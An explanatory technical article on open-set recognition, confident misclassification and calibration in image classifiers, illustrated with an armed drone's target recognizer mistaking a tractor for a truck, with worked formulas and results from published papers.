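# Open-set recognition and confident misclassification of unfamiliar objects by target classifiers

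## What happens when a target classifier meets an object it was not trained on

Open-set recognition is the task of identifying objects that belong to the classes a model was trained on and rejecting all others as unknown. Most image classifiers do only the first part. They are closed-set classifiers, trained on a fixed list of classes, and they assign every input to a class on that list. Automatic target recognition (ATR), the military term for software that detects and names targets in sensor data, has the same limitation. An ATR model trained only on the classes "tank", "truck" and "artillery" has no correct label for a farm tractor, and it may well label the tractor "truck" with high confidence.

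The classes on the list are the known classes. An object is familiar if it belongs to one of them and unfamiliar if it doesn't, however ordinary it looks to a person. The distinction matters for a small armed drone, especially one that selects targets without a person confirming each choice. Such a drone needs a reliable way to decline an engagement, which means holding back and then either following a preset safe behaviour or asking a human. It can decline because an object is unfamiliar only if its software can detect that the object is unfamiliar.

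### From camera image to labelled box

On a drone, the classifier is usually part of an object detector, which takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in between. The detector first produces many candidate boxes, usually around a thousand. It removes those with confidence below a threshold, and many designs then delete duplicates that cover the same object. Developers usually set the threshold where the detector performs best on test images of the known classes, so the choice doesn't account for unfamiliar objects. Training doesn't account for them either, because the detector learns to locate objects of the known classes and to treat everything else, including other objects, as background.

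Suppose a drone's detector is trained to detect tanks, trucks and artillery, and discards boxes with confidence scores below 0.5. The drone passes over a farm with a tractor, a cow and a heap of debris. The tractor has wheels, a cab and a bonnet, so the detector might label it "truck" with a score of 0.91. The detector might label the debris "artillery" because a long beam sticks out of it, but with a score of 0.34, so it discards that box. The cow might not produce a box at any score.

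### Ignored, misnamed or flagged

When the detector ignores an object, as it does here with the cow and the debris, the drone has no target there to strike. This is the mildest result, but the detector has not identified the debris as unfamiliar. It only gave the debris a low score, which a lower pass or a different angle could raise above the threshold. The drone also can't account for objects its detector ignores, which matters if the cow, or the farmer beside it, is standing next to a real truck.

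The tractor is a worse case because the detector has assigned an unfamiliar object to a known class, which is an open-set error, and every later step relies on the wrong label. If the drone is allowed to strike trucks, it may strike the tractor. High confidence makes this worse by removing the cue that might have prompted a second look.

A drone can rule out a target as unfamiliar only if its software flags the object as "unknown". Ordinary detectors have no such output, so developers have to add it. They commonly compute a familiarity score for each box and reject boxes that score below a second threshold. The software can also flag a real tank as unknown, and the risk of missing targets this way pushes users to lower the threshold.

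In one test of how often each outcome occurs, Montoya and colleagues ran YOLOv8, a widely used fast detector, on photographs that contained none of its 20 known classes, which were everyday ones such as dogs, horses and televisions. They used the detector's own confidence as the familiarity score. Among unfamiliar objects that resembled a known class, such as zebras, the detector reported 32.3% as a known class and flagged 11.0% as unfamiliar, which leaves about 57% ignored. Among objects that resembled no known class, it misnamed 18.7%, flagged 5.7% and ignored about 76%. Most of the objects that caused no open-set error were therefore ignored, and few were flagged.

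These rates come from one detector and one score, tested on everyday photographs rather than aerial views of vehicles. With a different detector, RT-DETR, and a score based on distance to training examples, the misnamed share on the same zebra-like images fell below 1%, but the flagged share still reached only 23%. Montoya and colleagues treat ignoring an unknown object as potentially as hazardous as misnaming it. That is right for a car, where the ignored object may be an obstacle in the road. For a drone that may strike, misnaming is the more serious error because it can lead to a strike on a tractor.

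### A new class or new conditions

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, a change in the classes, from covariate shift, a change in how the inputs look. If a classifier was not trained on tractors, a tractor is an example of semantic shift, and the classifier should reject it. A truck under snow or in evening light is an example of covariate shift, so the classifier should still identify it as a truck.

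A familiarity score does not automatically distinguish a new class of object from a familiar class that looks different. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, warn that a threshold on the classifier's output may reject an image that differs only slightly from what the network has learned. Whether such a rejection is a fault depends on the use. Yang and colleagues point out that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, developers may want a model to refuse anything that departs from its training data, even if it belongs to a familiar class. The designer of an armed drone could reasonably make the same choice and accept that the drone will reject more real targets. Some objects could fit either category, depending on how the people who wrote the class list define the class, which only they can settle. A burnt-out truck is a truck in unusual condition if the class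 means "anything built as a truck", but a new class if it means "a vehicle that can still drive".

Unfamiliar objects also differ in how closely they resemble the known classes. The tractor is "near" because it shares shape and parts with a truck. The cow is "far", but it would be near for a model that knows horses. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which accounts for this difference by sorting held-out classes into an "easy" and a "hard" set based on their similarity to the training classes.

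Far objects are often, but not always, easier to reject than near ones. *AOE* (2026) reports results for the simplest familiarity score, the highest class confidence, at a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images. With ten known classes of small photographs, the classifier accepted 48% of near unfamiliar images and 32% of far ones. With a hundred known classes, it accepted more of the far images (59%) than the near ones (55%).

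### What open-set recognition requires

*Toward Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, formally defined the problem in 2013. Under its definition, a classifier must be able to label an input either as one of the known classes or as unknown, rather than always return the most likely class. The paper describes object detection as perhaps the most familiar example, since an image may contain anything other than the class of interest and no training set can sample all of it.

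A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, which is a point in a feature space. Training images of trucks occupy some region of that space. A central idea in open-set recognition is open space, the area far from any training example, where nobody has a good basis for assigning a label. A simple linear classifier assigns labels there anyway. It draws a plane between trucks and tanks and labels everything on one side "truck", however far it is from the trucks in the training data. Its confidence also grows with distance from the plane, so the object least like the training examples can receive the most confident label.

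Open-space risk measures the problem. In words, it is the share of the territory a classifier labels as a known class that lies in open space. Scheirer and colleagues write it as

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

where f(x) is 1 if the classifier recognises the class at point x and 0 if it does not, O is the open space that receives the label, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of the class. A classifier could shrink this risk by refusing almost everything, so the definition adds a second term. Open-set recognition means finding the function f that minimises R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and the constant λ sets the balance between the two.

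The formula is more useful as a conceptual guide than for calculating risk. Scheirer and colleagues call it only one theoretical possibility, and *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) describes it as qualitative because nobody can quantify the risk from classes that are absent in training. It also applies mainly to objects whose features lie far from the training data. If a tractor's features fall among those of trucks, the tractor is not in open space, and a classifier with little open-space risk can still misclassify it.

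The same 2013 paper measures how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The farm example has three training classes, all of them targets, and six test classes, which gives an openness of about 18%. With a hundred unfamiliar classes instead of three, openness would be about 76%. Geng and colleagues noticed that the formula can give a negative value when a system has more training classes than targets, so they replaced the number of target classes with the number of training classes. The result for the farm example is the same. On this view, a fair test has to include classes that were held out of training.

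### Neighbouring problems

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs that differ from the training data, which in practice mostly means inputs from new classes. For an image classifier, this is nearly the same problem as open-set recognition. Yang and colleagues attribute the main differences to researchers' habits. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset into known and held-out classes and discourage extra training data, while OOD researchers take unfamiliar images from other datasets and often train on sample outliers. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), Miyai, Yang and colleagues judged that the boundary between the two problems had effectively disappeared in work on models that link images with text.

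Anomaly detection does not require the system to name objects. It treats all normal examples as one group and looks for anything that deviates from it, so it could mark the tractor as odd but could not tell a tank from a truck. Yang and colleagues apply the term to both new classes and new conditions, whereas *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) ties it to new conditions.

Classification with a reject option is the related method most likely to be confused with open-set recognition. Such a classifier withholds its answer when confidence is low, an approach that goes back to Chow's rule for rejecting doubtful inputs. Geng and colleagues stress that it still assumes a closed set, in which every object belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. It can handle a vehicle half hidden by trees that could be a truck or an artillery piece, where the correct class is available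 but the evidence is poor. A tractor in clear view poses a different problem if the classifier has no class for tractors. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey, states that "uncertain is not unknown". A classifier may be confident about an unfamiliar object, so a rule that rejects only doubtful cases can let it through.

### How tests measure rejection

A hypothetical test uses 200 familiar and 200 unfamiliar objects, with a familiarity-score threshold set to keep 95% of the familiar ones.

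| | Accepted as a known class | Flagged as unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (tanks, trucks, artillery) | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Unfamiliar (tractors, cows, debris) | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The software accepts 60 of the 200 unfamiliar objects, a false-positive rate of 30%. This rate is called the FPR95 because the threshold accepts 95% of familiar objects. A lower FPR95 is better. Recall is the share of unfamiliar objects that the software flags, here 140 of 200, or 70%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 140 of 150, or 93%.

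Precision, the share of accepted objects that are familiar, matters more to people on the ground. Here it is 76%, or 190 of 250. If the drone flies over farmland with the same 200 familiar objects but 2,000 unfamiliar ones, and the FPR95 is still 30%, it accepts 600 unfamiliar objects. Precision then falls to 24%, or 190 of 790.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random familiar object scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For example, if three trucks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and a tractor, a cow and some debris score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the truck scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, giving an AUROC of 89%. Yet any threshold that keeps all three trucks also lets in the tractor. Similarly, in one test with held-out classes in *TriScore*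 (2026), the energy score, a common familiarity score, reached an AUROC of 84.76% but had an FPR95 of 75.14%, meaning that about three in four unfamiliar images got through, which the AUROC alone would not show.

AUROC and FPR95 don't measure whether the software names an accepted object correctly. An accepted tank counts as a success even if the software calls it a truck, so *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) also reports the share of familiar objects that a model both accepts and names correctly at a given false-positive rate. In object detection, AUROC and FPR95 cover only the boxes that the detector returns. Montoya and colleagues found that a detector trained on road scenes returned no box for 59% of the images in one standard test set, so the published scores were based on the other 41%. Precision and recall over the labelled unfamiliar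 objects account for these missed objects. For YOLOv8 on near objects, 62% of the "unknown" flags fell on a real unfamiliar object, but it flagged only 11% of such objects.

The threshold for FPR95 is also set with hindsight, using the familiar objects in the test itself. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on recognising radio transmitters by their signals, distinguishes such a figure from the false-acceptance rate at a threshold fixed beforehand on other data. A drone can only use a threshold fixed beforehand. If engineers set it on summer images to accept 95% of trucks, it may not accept 95% of them in snow, and the share of tractors it accepts may differ from the share in the test.

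## Why networks give high confidence to unfamiliar objects

A classifier's confidence in a class is relative to the other classes it knows. If a tractor looks more like a truck than like a tank or an artillery piece, the classifier can give "truck" a confidence close to 1, even if the resemblance is slight. This happens partly because of how the network converts features into confidence and partly because of what it learns from its training images.

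### From features to confidence

A neural network first turns an image into features, numbers that rise or fall with patterns in the image. The last layer then computes a raw number for each class, called a logit. It multiplies each feature by a weight for that class, adds up the products and usually adds a constant. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and few of them match anything a person could name. An invented network with four simple features and no constant might compute the tractor's "truck" logit like this:

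| Feature | Strength in the tractor image | Weight for "truck" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Cab | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Road surface | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deep, ridged tread | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Logit** | | | **6** |

The tread is the strongest feature in the image, but it adds nothing to the truck logit. This network uses it to help recognise tanks, whose tracks have a similar pattern.

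The softmax function converts the logits into confidences that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

where z_k is the logit for class k and the sum runs over all the known classes. Suppose the tractor's logits are 2 for tank, 6 for truck and 1 for artillery. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 403.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5. The confidence in "truck" is 403.4 divided by 413.5, or 97.6%.

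Logits of −8, −4 and −9 give the same 97.6%. Each is 10 lower than before, so each exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels out in the division. Softmax confidence therefore depends only on the differences between logits. An object with little evidence for any class can receive the same confidence as an obvious truck if "truck" leads the other classes by the same margin. Some familiarity scores, such as the energy score, also use the overall level of the logits. Softmax also assigns no probability to "none of these", so with three classes the highest confidence can't fall below one third.

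Training pushes confidence up further. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. For a training image of a truck with a confidence of 97.6%, the loss is about 0.025, and a wider gap between the logits would lower it further. Training therefore tends to keep widening the gaps even after the network classifies the training images correctly. The loss does not penalise high confidence on a tractor if the training set contains no tractors.

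### A separate score for each class

Many detectors of the YOLO type use a sigmoid function instead of softmax. It converts each logit on its own, without reference to the other classes:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sigmoid converts a logit of 6 to a score of 0.998 and a logit of −4 to 0.018. With logits of −8, −4 and −9, no class scores above 0.018, so the detector would discard the box that softmax labelled "truck" at 97.6%. Older classifiers can work similarly. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) describes systems with one yes-or-no classifier per known class, which label an object unknown when every classifier rejects it.

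The sigmoid helps with objects that produce low logits for every class, as a cow might, but not with the tractor, whose wheels and cab produce a "truck" logit of 6 and so a score of 0.998. Softmax and the sigmoid both start from the same logits, so neither can correct a logit that is high because the object shares features with a known class.

### Confidence far from the training data

An image can resemble a class very little and still receive high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an automatic search to produce images that a network would place in a given class with high confidence. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but the search produced abstract patterns and static that no person would have identified. Networks trained on handwritten digits labelled such images as digits with 99.99% confidence. For a network trained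 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the median confidence was 88.1% with one type of pattern, about the same as for real photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues' explanation resembles the idea of open space. An image can lie within the region that a classifier assigns to a class, far from any boundary, and still be nothing like the training examples.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved part of this explanation in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. As long as the same units in a network stay at zero, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where x is the image and f(x) is the list of logits. The formula changes when a unit starts or stops outputting zero, so the space of inputs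 is divided into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula.

The proof multiplies all of an input's values by a growing factor s, which moves the input along a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex, so a straight line can't return to a region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there, each logit rises or falls at a constant rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, so the softmax confidence for its class approaches 100%. For instance, with two classes and a logit gap of 0.5 × s, the confidence is 73% at s = 2, 99.3% at s = 10 and 99.995% at s = 20.

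The result holds for almost every direction, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical rows in V. Identical rows would make the two classes' logits change at the same rate everywhere in the region. Hein and colleagues point out that neither an ordinary reject option nor temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant, would detect these inputs. The same reasoning applies only partly to sigmoid scores. If at least one logit keeps rising along the line, that class's score approaches 1, but if all the logits keep falling, every score approaches 0.

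Hein and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values stay within a fixed range. A picture of a tractor also differs from a picture of a truck in more than the scale of its pixel values. In a test on random noise, the noise typically had to be multiplied by about 8 before a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 99.9% confidence. In most cases, this put the values outside the range of a valid image. After the researchers forced the values back into that range, 99.9% of the noise images still received a confidence above 95%. Valid images can therefore receive extreme confidence, but a camera over a farm is unlikely to record scaled noise.

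The same paper includes more relevant measurements on real photographs. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 94.9% on test images of its own classes. The table gives its results on unfamiliar images before and after a form of training that enforces equal confidence in all classes on noise images. These noise images include altered versions that would otherwise receive high confidence.

| Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence, ordinary training | Mean confidence, noise training | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, noise training |
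|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred other classes) | 76.4% | 76.4% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.7% |

With ordinary training, the network was less confident on unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones, but not by enough to separate them. Noise training solved the problem for noise and largely solved it for house numbers, but made almost no difference for the CIFAR-100 photographs, which are the most similar to the training images. High confidence on everyday objects must therefore have causes other than distance from the training data.

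### Features that separate only the known classes

One cause is that a classifier needs to learn only the features that separate its known classes. A network trained on trucks, tanks and artillery can identify the trucks by their wheels and cabs, without learning what separates a truck from a tractor.

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that the highest logit works as a familiarity score mainly because it falls when familiar features are missing, and that it hardly responds to new features. They trained a network on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with a strength above 1 in each image. Images of the known classes had about ten such features on average, and images of the four held-out classes had about six.

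They also tested whether the missing features belonged to the object or its surroundings. They trained another network on eight everyday classes, such as dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, such as cats, buses and cars. They blurred the object in photographs of the known classes and left the background sharp, so any feature that changed had to depend at least partly on the object. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for 6.2 points of the shortfall in the held-out image with the lowest top logit. The other three types of object feature together accounted for about 1.3 points.

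Across the 857 held-out images, these logit-raising features explained nearly all the variation in the score. In the images the score was least able to identify as new, these features were even stronger than in an average image of the known class. The tractor is one such object, because its wheels and cab strongly raise the logit and its unusual parts don't lower it. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency to confuse new classes with similar known ones at high confidence.

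Unusual parts of an object can fail to affect the result at either of two stages. The network may have no feature that responds to them, and then no calculation on the features can recover the difference. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) attributes consistent misses in anomaly detection to new features that the network's encoding does not capture well. Or the network may have such a feature, but the last layer gives that feature a weight near zero for the predicted class, as with the tread in the invented example.

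In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) studied these small weights and found that every feature they analysed had a high weight for at least one class and a low weight for others. This makes sense for separating known classes, but the low weights can hide evidence that an object is unfamiliar. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.959 for familiar images and 8.143 for the unfamiliar images that the network had most confidently assigned to that class. A score that compared the features with their class averages, both before and after weighting, separated the two groups much better (0.647 against 0.369). This comparison covers one class and deliberately uses the hardest unfamiliar images, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

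Broader tests suggest that the effect depends on the network. Rabinowitz and colleagues used a measure that rewards a model for naming familiar images correctly and rejecting unfamiliar ones, where 1 is a perfect score. On ResNet-50, an older network, comparing only the weighted features with their class averages scored 0.365, comparing only the unweighted features scored 0.681, and the full method scored 0.699. On Hiera-H, a more recent network, the three scores were almost identical, at 0.807, 0.809 and 0.812, while the highest logit alone scored only 0.706. Much of the loss in the newer network therefore seems to come from the last layer adding all the products into a single number, rather than from the small weights.

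The overall strength of an unfamiliar object's features also follows no simple rule. Dietterich and Guyer cite several networks in which unfamiliar objects produce weaker features than familiar ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a method that relies on the opposite pattern and conclude that neither pattern holds consistently.

### Context and background

Ordinary training does not require a network to base its answer on the object. If most training photographs of trucks show roads and most photographs of tanks show open ground, road surface helps tell the two apart, and training will give it weight. In the invented example, the road adds 0.75 to the tractor's "truck" logit. On grass, with the other logits unchanged, the "truck" logit would be 5.25 and the softmax confidence about 95% instead of 97.6%. For a less truck-like object on a road, the background might account for more of the score.

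The 2014 experiment offers some evidence of such shortcuts. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' images contained a few features typical of the class but not the object itself. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Some images repeated a pattern many times, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The researchers took this as a sign that the network responded more to small and medium-sized details than to an object's overall structure. Water is background but stitching is part of a baseball, so the result is better evidence that the network relies on partial cues in general than that it relies on background in particular. The search also selected images for high confidence, so the results can't show how often ordinary scenes cause the same error.

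In the blurring test by Dietterich and Guyer, by contrast, features of the object explained most of the variation in their score. But they left out photographs with more than one object, and the subject of a typical photograph fills a good share of the frame. In a drone image, a vehicle may cover only a small patch of pixels, so the ground around it could have more influence, though these experiments don't establish how much.

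### Few examples of "none of these"

A training set for a closed-set classifier normally contains no images labelled "none of these". Detectors are a partial exception because the background they train on may include unlabelled objects, such as a tractor, but that can't prepare them for objects that never appear in the training images.

The obvious remedy is to add a class for everything else. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of this by retraining their networks with the misleading images in a class of their own. This failed for handwritten digits. Even after 15 rounds, when the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, new searches still produced images that the networks classified with 99.99% confidence. Retraining worked much better with ImageNet, where the median confidence for newly produced images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the extra class needed about seven times as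 many images as an ordinary one.

The retrained ImageNet network also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made with the same pattern generator, to the extra class. It had apparently learned to recognise the generator's style rather than unfamiliar things in general. The noise training in the earlier table was similarly limited, working for noise and for images far from the training classes but not for CIFAR-100. Training on examples of "none of these" mainly protects against objects that resemble those examples.

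### Bounding the region a classifier accepts

Another approach is to limit how far each class's region can extend. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that a threshold on softmax confidence improves open-set recognition somewhat, but concludes that nothing in the theory or practice of deep networks, even with such a threshold, satisfies the problem's formal definition. Researchers have made more progress on guarantees with support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

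In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues proposed the 1-vs-set machine, which adds a second, parallel plane behind the known class to limit the endless region behind a flat boundary. The classifier then accepts only the region between the two planes, but that region still extends infinitely in the directions parallel to them. Mahdavi and Carvalho note that the method therefore can't fully bound the space of a known class.

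A curved boundary can. With a radial basis function (RBF), an SVM measures the similarity between a new object x and a training example x_i as

K(x_i, x) = e^(−γ‖x_i − x‖²)

The similarity is 1 when the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. To decide whether the object is a truck, the SVM computes

f(x) = Σ_i y_i α_i K(x_i, x) + b

where y_i is +1 for trucks and −1 for everything else, α_i is a weight learned in training and b is a constant called the bias. It answers "truck" if the result is positive.

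Far from all the training examples, every similarity is close to zero, so the SVM's score is close to b. Mendes Júnior and colleagues use this to prove that the SVM accepts a bounded region if and only if b is negative. Suppose the weighted similarities add up to 1.2 near the training trucks. With b = −0.3, the score is 0.9 there and −0.3 far away, so the SVM accepts the trucks and rejects objects far from the training data. With b = +0.3, it accepts all those distant objects as trucks. Hein and colleagues similarly prove that an RBF network's confidence far from the training data approaches an even split between classes, or about 33% each for three classes.

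An ordinary SVM doesn't guarantee a negative bias, so Mendes Júnior and colleagues add a term, λb, to the quantity that training minimises. A large enough λ pushes the bias, b, below zero. They found that most ordinary SVMs already had a negative bias when separating one class from all the others, but only about half did when separating one class from one other. They suggest informally that examples of several other classes tend to surround the class of interest and close off its region. This is another reason to include varied examples of other objects in training, even if they can't cover everything.

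The guarantee has drawbacks. A higher λ gives more weight to the bound and less to fitting the training examples, and at the maximum λ, training has nothing left to adjust. Developers have to find a suitable value by trial on held-out data, and there is no proof that it will still give a negative bias in the final model. The method also works only with similarity measures that fall to zero with distance. A one-class SVM, which learns from examples of a single class, is a simpler way to bound a region, but Mahdavi and Carvalho report that one-class methods used alone do poorly at both recognizing known classes and rejecting unknown ones.

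In tests on nineteen datasets, the modified SVM ranked first on most measures, with two other methods close behind. One of those two doesn't guarantee a bounded region, so the guarantee may contribute little to accuracy on ordinary test data. A bounded region can also be large, and it doesn't exclude a tractor whose features fall among those of trucks. Developers could shrink the region by raising γ, which makes similarity fall off faster, but a region small enough to exclude the tractor may also exclude a snow-covered truck.

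## What calibration corrects and what it leaves uncorrected

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. A simple correction after training can bring many networks close to this standard for objects and conditions like those in their training data. If a classifier has no tractor class and labels a tractor "truck", the same correction can't make its confidence meaningful, because developers fit the correction on images in which every object belongs to a known class.

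### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y is the true class and P̂ is the confidence. No finite test can check every value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A hypothetical test on 200 tanks, trucks and artillery pieces might produce these results:

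| Confidence | Objects | Average confidence | Correct | Gap (points) | Gap × share of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 50% | 10 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 70% | 24 (60%) | 10 | 2 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 140 | 95% | 112 (80%) | 15 | 10.5 |
| **All** | **200** | **85.5%** | **146 (73%)** | | **12.5** |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of objects in each bin:

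ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where B_m is the set of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, acc is the share of correct answers and conf is the average confidence. The ECE here is 12.5%, and the classifier is overconfident. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, or 15 points in this example.

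A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. If 60% of the test objects are trucks, a classifier that answers "truck" with a confidence of 0.6 for every image has an ECE of zero, yet it can't tell a truck from a tank. ECE also depends on how researchers bin the confidences. For these reasons, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidences and the correct answer. It needs no bins and penalises a classifier that can't separate the classes.

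### Temperature scaling

Greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.85% for LeNet, a small, older network, and 16.53% for a much deeper and more accurate ResNet. In one training run, the share of wrong answers on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on those images rose as the network's confidence became less realistic.

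Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit by the same positive constant, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Developers leave the trained network unchanged and run it on labelled images held out from training. They then choose the temperature, T, that gives the lowest average loss on those images, using the same loss function as in training. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it.

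At a temperature of 2, the tractor's logits of 2, 6 and 1 become 1, 3 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 2.718, 20.086 and 1.649, which add up to 24.453. The confidence in "truck" is 82.1%, down from 97.6%. At a temperature of 5 it would be 55.0%, and at very high temperatures it would approach 33.3%. The classifier answers "truck" at every temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest.

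Temperature scaling fits only one number, yet it reduced the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of weights to the logits, overfitted the small held-out set and raised the ECE to 25.49%. Temperature scaling remains effective on familiar data. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 4.16% to 1.14%.

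### Unfamiliar objects are absent from the calibration data

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out images come from the same distribution as the images the network will later classify. The temperature fitted to the held-out images reflects how often the network confuses trucks with tanks or artillery, but not how often a tractor produces the logits of a truck.

A real truck with the same logits as the tractor (2, 6 and 1) also receives 82.1% confidence at a temperature of 2, so any correction that uses only the logits must treat the two alike. No temperature gives the tractor the right confidence either. All three available classes are wrong, so the right confidence would be zero, but softmax confidence in the leading class can't fall below one third.

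Suppose a calibrated classifier reports 100 familiar objects as trucks, each with a confidence of 82%, and 82 of them are trucks. If the drone also passes 50 tractors that receive the same confidence, only 82 of 150 reports are correct, or 55%. The classifier still reports 82%. The probability an operator needs is

P(truck) = P(known class) × P(truck | known class)

Calibration on familiar objects adjusts only the estimated probability that the label is correct if the object belongs to a known class. The probability that the object belongs to a known class depends partly on what is in the area, and a calibration set without unfamiliar objects, such as tractors, can't be used to estimate it.

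Ovadia and colleagues tested a comparable mixture with DNA sequences instead of images. They trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on sequences from those ten and from 60 others. Accuracy on the ten known classes alone was about 80%. In the mixed test, even with the best method, fewer than 65% of answers with at least 0.9 confidence were correct. Temperature scaling improved on the uncorrected network but did worse than an ensemble, which averages the confidences of several separately trained networks.

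The same researchers tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on images of house numbers. Of the methods they compared, temperature scaling spread confidence most evenly across the classes, which is better than assigning near certainty to one class. But a temperature above 1 also lowers confidence on familiar images, so lower confidence on house numbers doesn't by itself make them easier to distinguish from familiar images.

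### Familiar objects in new conditions

Calibration can also fail when every object belongs to a known class. Ovadia and colleagues distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 80 ways, using 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE across these distortions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
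|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped on average, but much of its benefit disappeared under the stronger distortions. Ensembles were more robust, and five networks provided most of the gain. Running five networks takes about five times the computation of one, a serious drawback on a small drone.

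Calibration error can also rise when images come from a new source, even if they haven't been deliberately distorted. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.54% on digits from the two collections used to develop it and 16.2% on digits from a third.

Newer networks can instead be underconfident on familiar data, meaning that they are right more often than their confidence implies. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%. But correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, which also raises confidence on unfamiliar objects. At a temperature of 0.5, the classifier's confidence that the tractor is a truck would rise from 97.6% to 99.96%.

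Underconfidence also helped keep these networks calibrated on poor images. Distortion reduced their accuracy relative to their confidence, which partly closed the gap between the two, so their ECE fell as the distortions grew stronger. Recalibration on clean images can remove this benefit. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the fourth of five distortion levels and by 3.4 points at the fifth.

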